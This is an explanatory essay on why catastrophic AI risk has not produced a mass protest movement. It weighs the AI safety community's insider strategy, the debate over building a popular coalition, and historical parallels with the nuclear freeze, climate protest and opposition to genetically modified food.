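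A related but weak explanation is that people like AI too much to protest against it. Waging Nonviolence described the public in 2025 as more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. If using chatbots made people complacent, regular users should worry less, but YouGov found in 2023 that they worried more about AI ending humanity. People also protest against climate change while using fossil fuels. Convenience may discourage people from boycotting ChatGPT, because they would have to do without it every day, but they can join a march and keep using it.

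### How the AI safety community chose to work through insiders

For years, many of the people who knew most about catastrophic risk chose not to campaign publicly. According to Transformer, they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, helped inspire OpenAI. They preferred to do research, take jobs at AI companies and talk privately to officials.

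This brought results. Insiders helped shape Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act, and Britain set up an institute that recruited leading researchers to test new models. But Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, the main complaints were that the community relied too much on theory and was too insular.

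If the public knows little about catastrophic risk, that is partly because informed people chose not to tell it. This gives some support to the knowledge-deficit explanation, but it means that the lack of a movement reflects a decision by experts as well as public ignorance. The experts' silence may even have misled people. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone, and sees that the people saying so are calmly writing papers, may conclude that they don't mean it.

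*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* applies the knowledge-deficit explanation to officials. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI takeover. Even organisations that worry about catastrophic risk often don't mention it. About ten of them wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own.

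The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and says readers should discount the argument accordingly. The estimate of what policymakers have heard comes largely from the author's own meetings. The post also gives a reason to doubt that information alone would change policymakers' minds. In one experiment, ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to just ahead of 53% of it. The author concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from people they trust, which is slower than filling a gap in their knowledge.

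### The dispute over building a popular movement

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular campaign would do more harm than good. One reason he gives is that a movement needs a fixed demand, whereas AI policy has to change with the technology. If thousands of people had marched in 2023 for a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would now be useless. By contrast, he says, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one goal that never changed.

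Supporters also couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits without changing their goal, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards issues that are easier to understand, such as jobs, inequality and dislike of big companies. Politicians could then satisfy its supporters with laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

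Leicht also worries that a movement would damage the credibility AI safety already has. The senators who voted down the ban on state AI laws believed opposition to the ban was genuine. If wealthy donors had been paying to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. Respectable research groups would also get the blame for anything extreme protesters did, particularly if the same donors funded both. Leicht would rather see separate groups campaign on narrow issues, such as sexual images of children, which the youth organisation Encode has campaigned against.

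Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks this is a way of avoiding politics. He told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI whatever safety researchers do, and that organised groups will decide what is in them. In his view, AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it joins forces with workers, parents and others with their own complaints. Their protests will be about jobs, surveillance and data centres, which he calls symptoms of one disease: a small set of billionaires with too much power and no guardrails.

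Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners must approach the subject by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio: the father worries about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and a daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. He would talk to them about these things before mentioning superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly advises advocates to stop correcting people's claims about data centres, because the corrections sound like another lecture to the uneducated masses.

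Some later events support Leicht. Marches about AI have drawn people with many different complaints, as he predicted. The man who allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home had posted in PauseAI's chat, and the group had to spend time explaining that it opposed violence. Sherman is himself an example of the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

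Association with radicals can also help a cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but the lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. He doubts it could happen in AI safety, which is small and has few donors.

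The broad coalition against AI companies could win many concessions without reducing the risk of extinction, a problem its supporters tend to overlook. A group that wants cheaper electricity might accept a data centre with its own power plant, and a union might accept superintelligence if its members kept their salaries. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm the coalition.

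But Leicht gives too little weight to how poor the alternative looks. Insiders' successes have proved easy to reverse, and AI safety has only weak public support and may never become a priority without allies. His narrow groups and McCoy's coalition are also more alike than they seem, because both would have parents campaign about children and artists about copyright. They differ mainly on whether people who fear extinction should openly lead or join the alliance. Neither side thinks that explaining the risk better would be enough to produce mass protests.

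### Nuclear weapons, climate change and genetically modified food

Three older movements also followed warnings by scientists about a technology or its effects.

| | Nuclear freeze | Climate | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent scientific warning | 1945 | 1988 | 1974 |
| Peak of protest | 1982 | 2019 | Late 1990s in Europe |
| Turnout | About a million in New York | Several million worldwide in one week | Mostly small actions |
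| What set it off | Reagan's talk of winning a nuclear war | Greta Thunberg's school strike | Imports of modified soya during the "mad cow" crisis |
| What the public knew | That the bomb could destroy cities | That scientists expected warming | Very little genetics |

#### The nuclear freeze

The scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to organise in 1945. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. Meyer writes that the first wave of concern lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Fear of China could have the same effect on concern about AI.

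Protest returned whenever events made the danger feel close. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Within about 18 months, a petition in Japan against nuclear weapons had more than 30 million signatures. The campaign to freeze American and Soviet nuclear arsenals grew in the early 1980s, after Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter, who had favoured arms control. The television film *The Day After* frightened many Americans, but it can't have caused the great march in New York, because it came out in November 1983, well over a year after the march.

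The freeze also bears on Leicht's argument about fixed demands. Reagan never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power was probably more important than the protesters, but Meyer credits the anti-nuclear campaigns with helping to limit testing, spending and some weapons. A movement with a crude demand may therefore still push governments towards a better policy than the one it asked for.

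#### Climate protest

Scientists had studied global warming for decades when James Hansen of NASA told the US Senate in 1988 that it had begun. News coverage soon became widespread, and polls around 1990 found that most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, though many confused it with the hole in the ozone layer. Hundreds of thousands of people marched over climate change in New York in 2014. In 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began protesting outside the Swedish parliament, and a year later organisers counted several million people in a week of worldwide strikes.

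Public understanding of the climate can't have improved enough in one year to explain that growth. Thunberg's strike gave people who already knew about the problem a simple thing to do, a leader, and a culprit in the adults she accused of stealing children's futures. Waging Nonviolence notes that the strike also built on decades of grassroots work.

Self-interest also doesn't easily explain climate protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on younger and future people, and that older, richer people may never suffer from their own emissions. If AI causes extinction within a decade, it will kill the protesters themselves, which should give them a stronger selfish reason to march. Yet climate marches have been thousands of times larger than marches about AI.

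#### Genetically modified food

In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the following year to agree on safety rules, and most of them soon became less worried. Public opposition came two decades later and was mainly about food. Genetically modified soya from the United States reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably infected people who ate beef. Ministers had spent years saying that beef was safe, so people had little reason to believe them about soya.

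Opponents of genetically modified crops, like opponents of data centres, found targets against which a few determined people could succeed. Activists pulled up trial crops and pressed supermarkets, which removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Few marches were very large, although organisers claimed that two million people worldwide joined one against the seed company Monsanto in 2013.

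People campaigned against genetically modified food without knowing much about genetics. In European surveys at the time, only about a third of people correctly rejected the claim that only modified tomatoes contain genes. A 2015 Pew survey found that 88% of American scientists thought modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but thought they understood the subject best. Many opponents also objected to patents and corporate control of farming, so their opposition didn't come only from misunderstanding the science. Their movement grew while most experts were reassuring them.

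#### Whether knowledge came before protest

The public knew about the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change long before it mobilised in large numbers. Protest peaked 37 years after a prominent warning in the case of the American nuclear freeze campaign, and 31 years after in the case of climate. By that standard the AI movement is very young, because the extinction statement came out in 2023. But someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can't wait three decades, and even the campaign against the British slave trade, which Joseph Miller takes as a hopeful example, needed 20 years to win its first major law.

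People had to believe that something was wrong before they would protest, but they didn't have to understand the science. For nuclear weapons and climate, that belief originally came from scientists. The basic facts about nuclear weapons changed little between quiet years and years of mass protest, so knowledge can't explain the difference. For opponents of genetically modified food, distrust of the government and large companies was enough. Much of the public's knowledge came from the movements, which held meetings, printed leaflets and got their cause into the news.

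These three cases, however, are famous partly because so many people took part. As Cantoni and colleagues point out, researchers usually study movements after they have become large. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors have repeated the warning ever since, and resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year, but no mass movement has formed around them.
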